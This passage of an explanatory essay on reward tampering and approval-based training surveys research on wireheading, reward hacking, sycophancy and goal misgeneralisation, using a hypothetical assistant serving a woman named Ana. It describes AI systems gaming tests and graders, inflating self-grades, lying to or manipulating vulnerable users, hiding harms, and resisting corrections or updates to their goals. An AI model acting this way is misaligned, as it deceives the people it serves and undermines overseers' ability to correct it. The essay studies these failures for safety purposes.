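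The argument resumed in 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter in which he asked whether Hibbard's machine would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) calls this scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person.

In a second email to him, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky agrees that a superintelligence could easily tell human smiles from microscopic smiley faces. The question is which it would count as a success. If its training examples are three human smiles, labeled positive, and a dozen dogs, cats, boats and cars, labeled negative, then a rule that accepts only human smiles fits them perfectly, and so does a rule that also accepts microscopic smiley faces. Nothing in the examples favors the rule the programmers had in mind, and greater intelligence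 would not change that. In an earlier reply (Yudkowsky, 2006), he also explained why correction would come too late. A young AI can't make microscopic faces, so nobody tells it that they don't count. Once it can, the enormous number of smiles it makes outweighs the frowns of a few programmers.

By then Hibbard had changed his design. In his first email of the exchange (Hibbard, 2006), he quoted his 2004 proposal that the machine keep learning what happiness is and be rewarded for that learning when people agree with it. Yudkowsky replied that tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could supply the agreement. In his last reply (2006), Hibbard pointed out that people agree very widely about what counts as a human being, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do.

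A perfect model of Ana's signal supports Hibbard's position on the smiley faces. It gives a smiley face no reward, because a drawing has no brain and does not affect hers. The same is true of the mannequins and the loudspeakers, unless Ana perceives them. But a perfect model would not stop the AI from using euphoride, which would act on Ana's brain and produce a real signal.

Robin Lee Powell, another participant, pressed this point in an exchange with Hibbard about the meaning of happiness (2006). Powell thought the machine would find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that its goal would be long-term life satisfaction, and that most people would not see this satisfaction in someone whose pleasure centers were permanently on. They would look for an active life with love, meaningful work and good conversation. Hibbard's answer is sensible, but it replaces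 the signal with people's opinions about which lives are satisfying. Powell explained that he himself showed restraint because he cared what people said they wanted, while Hibbard's AI would care only about what made them happy.

Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012), Hibbard conceded that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He did not concede the argument about smiley faces, which he considered moot. His 2014 book illustrates the error with an AI that is rewarded for helping a man, and then operates on the man's brain so that its rewards no longer depend on helping.

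The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such outcomes *perverse instantiation*, meaning that an AI achieves its goal as literally stated, but in a way its designers never intended. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Hibbard's proposal led Bostrom to ask how such an AI would judge its success. In Bostrom's best-known examples, an AI told to make people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent grins, and an AI told to make them happy puts electrodes in their pleasure centers. A perfect model of reward rules out the grins, since paralysis is presumably unpleasant, but it allows the electrodes.

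In Hibbard's revised design, simulated people rate possible futures from 0 to 1. In the faulty version, the person in each future rates it, so if the AI had altered Ana to love an empty room, she would give that room a 1. In the corrected version, a simulation of the present Ana explores a detailed audiovisual reconstruction of the future and then rates it. She would presumably give the empty room a rating near 0, with or without the electrode. Whether she would reject the simulated Marta depends on whether the reconstruction shows her that nobody is there.

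The correction abandons the reward signal as the target, because Ana is now judging a future instead of reacting to it. It also ties the AI to her present values. Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to go on serving outdated values, and asked whether we would want the prejudices of past centuries to govern us now. His AI would therefore relearn people's values periodically. But he saw that an AI might predict that an update would make it less effective at its current goal, and try to prevent the update.

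### When tampering pays

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) works out in general when an AI has a reason to interfere with its own reward. It distinguishes the *intended reward*, which measures what the designers want, from the *observed reward*, which the agent receives. *Reward tampering* means raising the observed reward by interfering with the process that produces it. An agent can tamper with the reward function itself or with the information that the function receives. In Ana's case, the electrode and the alteration tamper with the function, and the simulated visit tampers with the information.

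Their method is to draw the agent's decisions, the states of the world and the rewards as points in a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent can have an incentive to change the reward function only if a path leads from a decision through the function to a later reward. The diagram can therefore prove that there is no incentive, but a path doesn't prove that there is one.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent receives:

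R = d × (diamonds in the goal area) + k × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended reward is d = 1 for each diamond delivered and k = −1 for each rock, but the program starts with these values swapped. The user corrects them if the agent visits the user's square. The agent can also visit two other squares to switch d and k between −1 and 1 itself. Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. An agent that visits the user and delivers only the diamond gets 1 per step. An agent that sets both d and k to 1 and delivers everything gets 1 + 2 = 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. The best strategy for a standard reinforcement learner is therefore to tamper with d and k.

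In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) tested whether real learners do something similar. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received the grade as its reward. In another, it also graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a third, it did not grade itself.

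In theory, cheating gives a higher return whatever the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a model that always awards itself 1 has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it gives one honest answer worth 0.2 and then cheats forever, its return is 0.2 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.2. Each honest answer lowers its reward at that step by the difference between 1 and what the answer is worth.

Llama's results on summarization followed the theory closely. When its grades of its own work set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under outside evaluation. The gap between its average grade and its accuracy was about 0.92. The gap was still about 0.55 when the grades had no effect on reward, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. For film reviews, the gap was smaller, about 0.20 with self-reward and near zero or negative without it. Mistral also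 inflated its grades but still got about 75% of its arithmetic right, so a learner can tamper with its reward and do useful work at the same time.

This is the easiest kind of tampering, because the model only has to write down a high number and nobody has to build an electrode. The result shows that ordinary training can lead a model to such a shortcut within 500 rounds without anyone pointing it out, but it doesn't show that these models planned anything.

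### Protecting the reward function

One obvious precaution is to isolate or encrypt the program that computes the reward. Everitt and colleagues do not expect this to keep working as agents become more capable, and nobody could isolate or encrypt Ana's brain.

One way to remove an agent's incentive to change its reward function is to have it judge all future outcomes by its current function, including those in which the function has changed, as Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested. Changing the function then brings no direct benefit. If the assistant judges outcomes by Ana's present function, it no longer has the signal objective, and the electrode's score falls from 10 to 0.

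The side effects depend on whether the agent foresees that a change to the reward function would change its own later behavior. If it does, it has a reason to keep the function as it is. In the grid, such an agent avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If the developers updated the assistant's copy of Ana's reward function every year, the assistant would have a reason to keep her from developing new tastes, or to stop the developers from measuring them.

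The alternative is an agent that plans as if its current function would always guide it. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user or touch the switches, and it ends up collecting diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its function from accidents. If an illness or an advertiser changed what Ana finds rewarding, the assistant would adopt the change at the next update.

A different approach makes the agent treat the user's corrections as evidence about a fixed intended reward function, which the agent cannot alter. The agent then has an incentive to seek informative evidence, which is mostly good, though it might interrogate the user forcefully to get more. The approach also depends heavily on the designers' assumptions about how the evidence relates to what the user wants. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as noise.

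Alternatively, the agent can use the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. For Ana, this might be the function she would have had if the assistant had left her alone. That removes the incentive to manipulate her, but it also discards good changes that the assistant causes. If she came to love singing only because the assistant suggested the choir, the assistant would give her love of singing no weight.

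These results also rest on assumptions, one of which fails for Ana. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is private to the agent, so that changing it affects the world only through the agent's actions. But Ana's reward function also affects what Ana does. Suppose a small change to her brain would make her love overtime. She would earn more, and her present reward function might give a high score to the holidays she could then afford. In that case, the assistant would have a reason to alter her even though it judged everything by her present function.

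### Protecting what the function receives

Freezing the reward function doesn't prevent the simulated visit, because the simulation gives the function false input without changing it. In another version of the grid, the agent can stick fake diamonds on its camera, and the reward function counts them as real. Everitt and colleagues prove that a reward function with access to the agent's whole history can avoid this, since it can reward only a sequence of actions that completes the task. But designers who knew the right sequence could program it directly.

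*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) offers a more practical remedy for the problem of the *delusion box*, an imaginary device that lets an agent choose its own observations. The paper proposes basing the agent's reward on what it believes about the world instead of on what it observes. In one example, an agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses a hidden feature of its surroundings. It is right 99% of the time if it observes them normally, but only half the time if it overwrites its observations, so it leaves its observations alone. Similarly, an agent that has stuck fake diamonds on its camera knows that it has no more diamonds than before.

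The remedy requires a reward function that interprets the agent's beliefs correctly. One version of the agent might represent 90% confidence that a diamond is in place as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained version might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behavior. An agent that anticipated this could resist improvements to its understanding of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) adds that basing reward on states does not guarantee that an agent will avoid self-delusion, because some objectives directly favor it.

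A further difficulty in Ana's case is that the assistant knows the simulated Marta is a simulation, so it is not the one being deceived. If its objective is to raise Ana's signal, accurate beliefs only help it choose a more convincing simulation. An assistant rewarded for correctly believing that her signal is high would still use the electrode, because the signal is part of the real world and the electrode does raise it.

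Hibbard's remedy helps Ana only if the assistant's reward depends on its beliefs about something other than her signal, such as whether Marta is really in the room and wants to be there. The developers would have to choose what to use in place of her signal for each of Ana's rewards, such as food, music and company, and then show the assistant how to recognize it.

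## What AI systems learn when trained on human approval

Although nobody has trained an AI on a person's complete reward signal, developers have trained many on game scores, ratings and thumbs-up clicks. There is therefore plenty of evidence about what happens when an AI is trained to increase a number that stands for something people want.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the CoastRunners boat, which circled for points instead of finishing the race. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. But the agent found a lagoon with three targets and timed its circles to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

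OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented this. But people can also reward the wrong thing. In 2017, OpenAI had people watch through a single camera and judge a simulated robot hand that was learning to grasp an object. The hand learned to position itself between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues.

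A perfect model of the judges would not have helped, because it would have correctly predicted that they would approve of the fake grasp. Training on approval can therefore go wrong even when the AI knows exactly what people will approve of. A perfect model prevents only the failures caused by predicting approval inaccurately.

### When the model of approval is wrong

People can't rate every answer that a language model gives in training, so developers often train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes mistakes, the language model may learn to exploit them.

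Measuring this directly would take a very large number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of the people. This *gold* model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller *proxy* models learned from its judgments. The researchers then optimized for a high proxy score and measured what happened to the gold score. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores train the language model. The results fitted these formulas:

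Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the average gold score, which starts at 0, and d measures how far the answers have moved from the language model's original ones. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) Roughly, α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it.

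For best-of-n sampling, KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.3 (invented values). With 10 answers, KL is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, so d is 1.18 and the gold score is 1.18 × (1 − 0.3 × 1.18) = 0.76.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
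| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With these numbers, choosing among about 43 answers works best. With more, the answer with the highest proxy score gets worse on average even as that score keeps rising, which is called *overoptimization*. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it successfully on up to 60,000.

The gold score probably falls because of answers unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the proxy may keep scoring answers higher the longer they get. The model of Ana had the same problem on the evening of untried sedatives, when it was accurate on everything she had done before but wrong about the plan the assistant chose. Random noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, about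 half of any apparent gain would be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly but would not drop.

Larger proxies and more data made the problem less severe. Penalizing the language model for moving too far from its original answers gave no better trade-off than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits the curves from methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. But an imperfect proxy isn't always harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy still ranks answers correctly if it rates them all too high by the same amount, so the top-rated answer is still the best one.

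A newer kind of training uses a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models with a cheap judge and regularly had the same answers graded by a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. On difficult medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also an AI and may have its own biases, but a fixed bias could not make one score fall while the other rises.

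Yang and colleagues then hid a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying any one of them. This only partly helped. On the science questions, the largest model's score still fell by 18.0 points with 30% hidden and 16.4 points with 50% hidden, compared with 21.5 points with none hidden.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points during training. By the end, it got 141 questions wrong that it had first answered correctly, and improved on only 4. Meanwhile, its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

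With a perfect model of the true score, this could not have happened, because raising the training score would also have raised the true score. But Gao and colleagues mention another source of overoptimization, a mismatch between the judgments people give and what they actually want. Their experiment could not detect this mismatch because it treated the gold model's score as the truth.

### When people approve of what harms them

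Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied that mismatch by training chatbots on feedback from AI-simulated users, with no reward model in between. In each round, the chatbot talked to many of these users. Conversations that a user particularly liked got a thumbs-up, and those a user particularly disliked got a thumbs-down. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made the chatbot more likely to give answers like the ones users had liked. The researchers repeated this until the feedback stopped improving. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used four settings with about 128,000 opening situations.

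| Setting | The user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Badly wants to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants to book a trip but can't see that the booking tool has failed | Pretend that the booking worked, or discourage the trip |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that the user is more likely to try it |
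| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The original chatbot rarely did anything harmful, except sometimes in the action-advice setting. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned it too.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs. The researchers therefore made only some of the therapy users *gameable*, meaning harmful answers could win their approval. The opening descriptions hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do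 this when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to mix in standard safety training data, up to 75% of the total. In therapy conversations, this hardly reduced the harmful behavior, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter people or tell them what they want to hear. Developers who relied on those tests would have thought the chatbot was safer than it was. Even without this remedy, the tests often failed to distinguish the harmful chatbots from the original.

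The other remedy was to have a second AI remove harmful conversations before each round of training. The researchers tried several versions, including one with written principles and one that taught the chatbot to avoid the removed conversations. These often helped, but none was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of traveling, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. This is harder to detect than a lie about a booking, which the user would discover at the airport.

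When the researchers let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning privately, it nearly always justified its harmful advice as good for the user's well-being, sometimes by misreading the situation. This doesn't show whether the chatbot was deliberately manipulating anyone, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The use of simulated users is a serious limitation. In the action-advice setting, users who took the harmful action always enjoyed it, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They also cite a separate study in which chatbots trained on human ratings learned to mislead real people about whether answers were correct. The result with 2% of users matters most because it requires only that some people are easy to manipulate and that the chatbot can tell which ones.

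A thumbs-up is also a much cruder signal than Ana's reward over the rest of her life. If the assistant told her it had booked a flight when it hadn't, she would be furious at the airport. A perfect model would predict this and give the lie a low score. It would also count any illness that taking drugs might cause. Some of the chatbots' bad behavior arose because their training covered only a conversation or two, and an objective that covered Ana's whole life would discourage it.

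It would not discourage the remark about the weather. If Ana stays at home, has a pleasant weekend and never learns that the booking tool failed, her reward signal may be as high as if she had traveled. The assistant also has no reason to prefer good arguments to bad ones if both persuade her and she never notices the difference. The chatbots had to work out from hints who was easy to influence, while an assistant with a perfect model of Ana would know exactly which kinds of influence worked on her. Williams and colleagues expect models adapted to individual users to make manipulation worse.

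### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that many people found absurdly flattering. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

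OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, including measures of correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can also favor agreeable answers. The update also made more use of what ChatGPT remembered about users, which OpenAI found made sycophancy worse in some cases. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

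OpenAI's tests before the release did not include one for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it. Users' approval had helped to train the model and was then part of OpenAI's evidence that the training had worked, so tests of an AI trained to please people need to measure something other than approval.

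OpenAI's first explanation was that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This is a step toward the proposal for Ana, whose assistant considers her reward over a lifetime. The change would probably reduce flattery that people soon tire of or that leads them into decisions they regret. But suppose Ana's assistant tells her every week that she sings beautifully, and she enjoys this for forty years without ever finding out how she could have improved. Her long-term satisfaction would be high. The developers could call this a failure only if they cared about something besides her reward, such as whether she knows how well she sings.

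More recent reports from AI companies suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy. In its 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model as markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more often discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. Developers have to decide how much encouragement is good for people, and they can't determine that from approval alone.

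Models have also become more honest about their work. According to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, when models were asked to describe a coding session that had gone badly, Sonnet 4.6 gave a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, Fable 5 4.6% and Mythos 5 6.0%. These gains are large, but they are averages, and the chatbots that targeted 2% of users would also have looked good on average.

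Reward hacking has not disappeared either. Digital Applied also reports that, in coding tasks where cheating was especially easy, about 24% of training episodes showed signs that the model was privately aware of being graded, and 6% involved active exploitation. *Reward Hacking* describes two earlier cases from tests of Claude Mythos Preview. When asked to make a program run faster, the model moved the slow part to where the test did not time it. When asked to build a forecasting program, it found the data that the grader would use and trained the program on it. Unlike the CoastRunners boat, which found its lagoon by trial and error, the model had to understand how the test worked to use these tricks.

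### A correct reward and a different goal

Premise 4 can also fail because an AI learns to pursue something other than its reward. Suppose the developers use a perfect model of Ana's signal to train the assistant's neural network. During training, her signal is high whenever a friend visits, and she always thanks the assistant afterward. A network that aims for high reward and one that aims to be thanked both do well. The reward is correct every time, but it is the same for both goals. The goals lead to different behavior only later, when the assistant discovers that it can get more thanks by creating small emergencies and resolving them.

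In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes explains how goal misgeneralization arises in agents that plan. Such an agent chooses between plans using its value function, as a person does when refusing an addictive drug. The value function may disagree with the reward function about a new kind of plan. If the agent tries the plan, the reward corrects its value function for next time. But if the plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

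Most of us are glad when people refuse such drugs, and Ana might similarly benefit if her assistant fails to learn her reward signal. If that signal is a poor target, the assistant might learn a better one, such as wanting her friends to really visit. Byrnes considers a general version of this idea, in which flaws in the reward function and flaws in what the AI learns from it cancel out. This could happen, but two errors can combine badly in many more ways, and nobody has given a reason to expect them to cancel out.

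It is often hard to tell which goal a system has learned. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the harmful behavior spread to situations the chatbots had not trained on, which suggests they had learned something broader than a few tricks. They could have learned a goal of earning thumbs-up clicks or of agreeing with people, or just a habit of agreeing with people who seem dependent. All three would have produced much the same conversations in training.

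### Rewards from the world, adjusted by feedback

The best-known recent proposal for using signals like Ana's is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton object to training on expert judgments because experts usually judge an action before anyone has seen its results, so the AI cannot discover strategies its judges fail to appreciate. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure an action's actual results. A health assistant's reward could depend on a user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor's on exam results. Grounded rewards can also come from people's experiences. Instead of asking a chef to judge a cake recipe, the AI could ask someone who ate the cake whether it was tasty.

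No single measurement would cover everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines many of them into one reward and adjusts the combination as the user gives feedback. Suppose Ana wants to get fitter, and the assistant's reward is 0.8 × steps + 0.2 × sleep, with both measured on the same scale. If the assistant gets her to walk so much that she is exhausted and complains, the network might change the reward to 0.4 × steps + 0.6 × sleep. Her feedback is the higher-level goal, and the assistant pursues the measurements only to improve it. Silver and Sutton also say one could regard the feedback as the AI's single overall objective, which makes their plan quite similar to the proposal for Ana.

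They think this arrangement could make AI safer, because people could correct a bad reward function before it did much damage. Their example is an AI that makes paperclips and would otherwise use up all the Earth's resources. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says that an AI whose overall goal was human well-being, and which understood people's distress and happiness signals, would change course as soon as its paperclips began to upset people. Silver doesn't claim to have the answers and thinks the idea needs an enormous amount of research. The paper also says that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods.

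Byrnes replies with examples of how an AI could raise each reward. It could force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them, or attach the step counter to a paint shaker. It could drug the user to increase sleep, or bribe the Spanish examiner. If its reward included distress and happiness signals, it could force or modify people to produce the right ones.

A perfect model of Ana's reward signal would rule out several of these examples. Shaking her step counter gives her no reward, and she would hate exercising under threat. The bribed examiner is less clear, since she might be delighted to pass and never learn about the bribe. Modifying her would still work, for the same reason the electrode would.

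The adjustable weights don't reassure Byrnes either. If an AI that strongly maximized any combination of a hundred measurements would be dangerous, even a clever system for choosing among the combinations could only pick a dangerous one. Silver and Sutton could answer that the feedback only has to keep moving the AI away from bad combinations, not find a perfect one. Engineers usually work this way, by training an agent, seeing what it does wrong, changing the reward and trying again.

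Byrnes agrees that this works well today and expects it to keep working for some time. It fails once an AI can plan well enough to treat the engineers' corrections as an obstacle. An AI that wants more steps from Ana, and foresees that her complaint would change its goal, has a reason to stop her from complaining. Even if an AI learned its goals while it was still too weak to coerce anyone, and its early attempts earned negative feedback, it might learn only to avoid the kinds of coercion that people notice. The booking chatbot did something similar on a small scale when it switched to discouraging trips after the filter removed its lies.

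Short-term rewards, such as Ana's fitness over the next hour, would weaken an AI's incentive to prevent corrections. But they would also rule out the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. An assistant rewarded only for the next hour would never have suggested the choir.

Byrnes's argument is about agents that learn nearly everything by reinforcement. He thinks the apparent kindness of present language models is some evidence of real good behavior, because they acquire most of their habits by imitating human writing. An agent that learned from grounded rewards would have no such habits, and would be considerate only if its reward function made consideration worthwhile. Byrnes is forecasting how systems nobody has built yet would behave, so the experiments with chatbots can support his argument only indirectly.

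Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Silver has since spoken about safety more generally. Harris (2025) reports in *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* that Silver told an audience in Heidelberg that reinforcement learning belongs in areas where mistakes are small, so that an AI can learn from them to avoid big ones. This is sensible advice for running a laboratory, but it is harder to apply to an assistant that runs much of someone's life, because the person who would have to report a series of small manipulations may never see them as a mistake.

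In *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, an article from April 2026, Silver says that developing agents inside simulations will let researchers see how they behave toward others, including less intelligent beings. This would catch an agent that mistreats others whenever it gains by doing so, but not one that can recognize a simulation and behaves well only there. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 can largely tell an evaluation from real use, although so far this has had only modest effects on its behavior.

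## One person's signal and everyone else

Premise 5 is that one person's signal is enough, but much of what the assistant does for Ana also affects other people. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An AI has *direct alignment* if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of the effects on others. It has *social alignment* if it takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of the paper's examples, a developer named Mark builds a recommendation program to keep people on a social network. He learns that it is making society more polarized but leaves it unchanged. The program does what Mark wants and harms other people. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that the developers need only direct alignment with Ana.

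### How strangers enter the calculation

Suppose Ana needs an apartment. The assistant can find one that would bring her a reward of 7 and harm nobody. It can also persuade a landlord to push out an elderly tenant, and that apartment would bring her 10. Ana is compassionate, so she would lose 15 if she learned about the tenant. If the probability that she learns is q, the second apartment's expected reward is 10 − 15q, which is more than 7 when q is below 0.2. An assistant that is 90% sure of keeping the secret will therefore choose the second apartment.

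More compassion doesn't reliably help the tenant. If Ana would lose 30 instead of 15, q has to be below 0.1, and the assistant has a stronger reason to make sure she never finds out. A callous user would gain 10 from the apartment whether or not they found out, so the assistant would have no reason to hide anything.

Korinek and Balwit point out that under direct alignment, other people count only as far as the operator is altruistic. A perfect altruist's goals would solve this problem, as long as the altruist was right about what others wanted. This holds for goals about other people's lives, which Ana has. She wants the tenant to keep the apartment whether or not she ever hears about it. Her reward signal can't reflect this, because it responds only to what reaches her brain. So when the developers replace her goals with her signal, they remove the protection her altruism would have given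 strangers.

Picking the most generous person alive would not help. If that person enjoys giving to charity, a fake letter of thanks would be as rewarding as a real one, so the assistant could forge one and keep the money for its user.

### Whose signal, and from which year

People's reward functions seem to differ a good deal, so the developers probably can't treat Ana's as a sample of everyone's. Rolls describes an experiment in which the sight and flavor of chocolate produced much more activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of people who crave chocolate than in that of people who don't. The part of the cortex that represents taste responded equally in both groups, so they probably tasted the same thing but found it rewarding to different degrees.

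Other studies concern *anhedonia*, a loss of pleasure or interest. Daniels, Wellan and colleagues (2025), in *Anhedonia relates to reduced striatal reward anticipation in depression*, analyzed brain scans of 227 people who could win money by pressing a button quickly. Among people with depression, those who reported more anhedonia had a weaker response in part of the striatum while they waited for a chance to win. People with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder did not show this pattern. The anhedonia score came from only three questions, but the result suggests that people can report the same loss of interest and have quite different responses to reward.

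Weaker responses to reward don't always change what people do. *Inefficient integration between effort and reward in anhedonia* reports weaker EEG responses both to cues that predicted a reward and to news of winning it. But in *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, people with anhedonic traits did no worse at a task in which they chose repeatedly among three options and learned which gave the most reward.

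Psychopathic traits often go with stronger brain responses to reward. *Neuroimaging Metrics of Drug and Food Processing in Cocaine-Dependence* cites studies in which the ventral striatum responded more strongly to money and drugs in adults with these traits. Researchers disagree about which of the traits explain the difference. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* describes one study that attributes the stronger response to interpersonal and emotional traits, and another that attributes it to impulsive and antisocial ones.

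Most of these experiments measured blood flow during anticipation, so they may reflect wanting more than primary reward. Still, they suggest that if developers added up such responses from many people, some depressed people would count for less than others, and some people with psychopathic traits would count for more.

One person's responses also vary over time. Mattoni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response*, scanned four people about twice a week, for 44 usable sessions. Stable differences between the four accounted for 7% to 15% of the variation in reward responses on a task like the one with the button, and for between nearly 0% and 36% on a card-guessing game. Measurement noise doesn't seem to be the main reason these shares were low, because responses within a single run were fairly consistent. Mood and alertness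 explained up to 31% of one participant's variation.

Four people are too few to show how much people in general differ. *Striatal Response to Reward Anticipation as a Biomarker for Schizophrenia* retested 55 healthy people and 67 patients after three months and found moderate consistency in the healthy group but poor consistency in the patients.

A person's response to reward also changes over years. According to *Raging Hormones*, studies that followed the same people over time found that the striatum's response to reward rises from early adolescence, peaks in mid-adolescence and then declines. *Prefrontal cortex development and its implications in mental illness* similarly describes a sharp increase between ages 13 and 17.

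A perfect model would get all of this right, including the effect of a bad night's sleep. But the developers would still have to choose the age at which to model Ana. At fifteen, she might get far more reward from a motorcycle than at forty, when she would rather put the money in a pension. Adding up her rewards over a lifetime doesn't avoid the choice, because the developers would then have to choose a discount factor, which determines how much each age counts.

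Choosing the person is even harder if the AI will affect many people. Gabriel asks who would be the moral expert an AI could learn from, and whether developers should exclude people who behave unethically. To answer, developers would have to judge people by some standard other than their reward signals. For a personal assistant, though, the obvious choice is the person who uses it.

### The case for a personal assistant

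The best defense of premise 5 is that Ana's signal needs to guide only her own assistant, which books her trips and answers her mail, much as a lawyer works for one client. The law protects the elderly tenant, and Ben across the street has his own assistant to look after his interests. No one has to decide whose welfare matters more or get everyone to agree on a moral theory. This is a good defense when the assistant is choosing a film or planning a quiet evening.

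The law protects other people less well when the assistant can gain by breaking it. Suppose an illegal shortcut would bring Ana 3 units of reward, and a fine would reduce her reward by 50. If the chance of getting caught is 2%, the expected loss is only 1, so the assistant takes the shortcut. The developers could sensibly forbid it from ever breaking the law, but then that rule would protect other people, and Ana's signal would not be enough. Korinek and Balwit add that new AI capabilities can cause harms that existing laws and norms don't cover.

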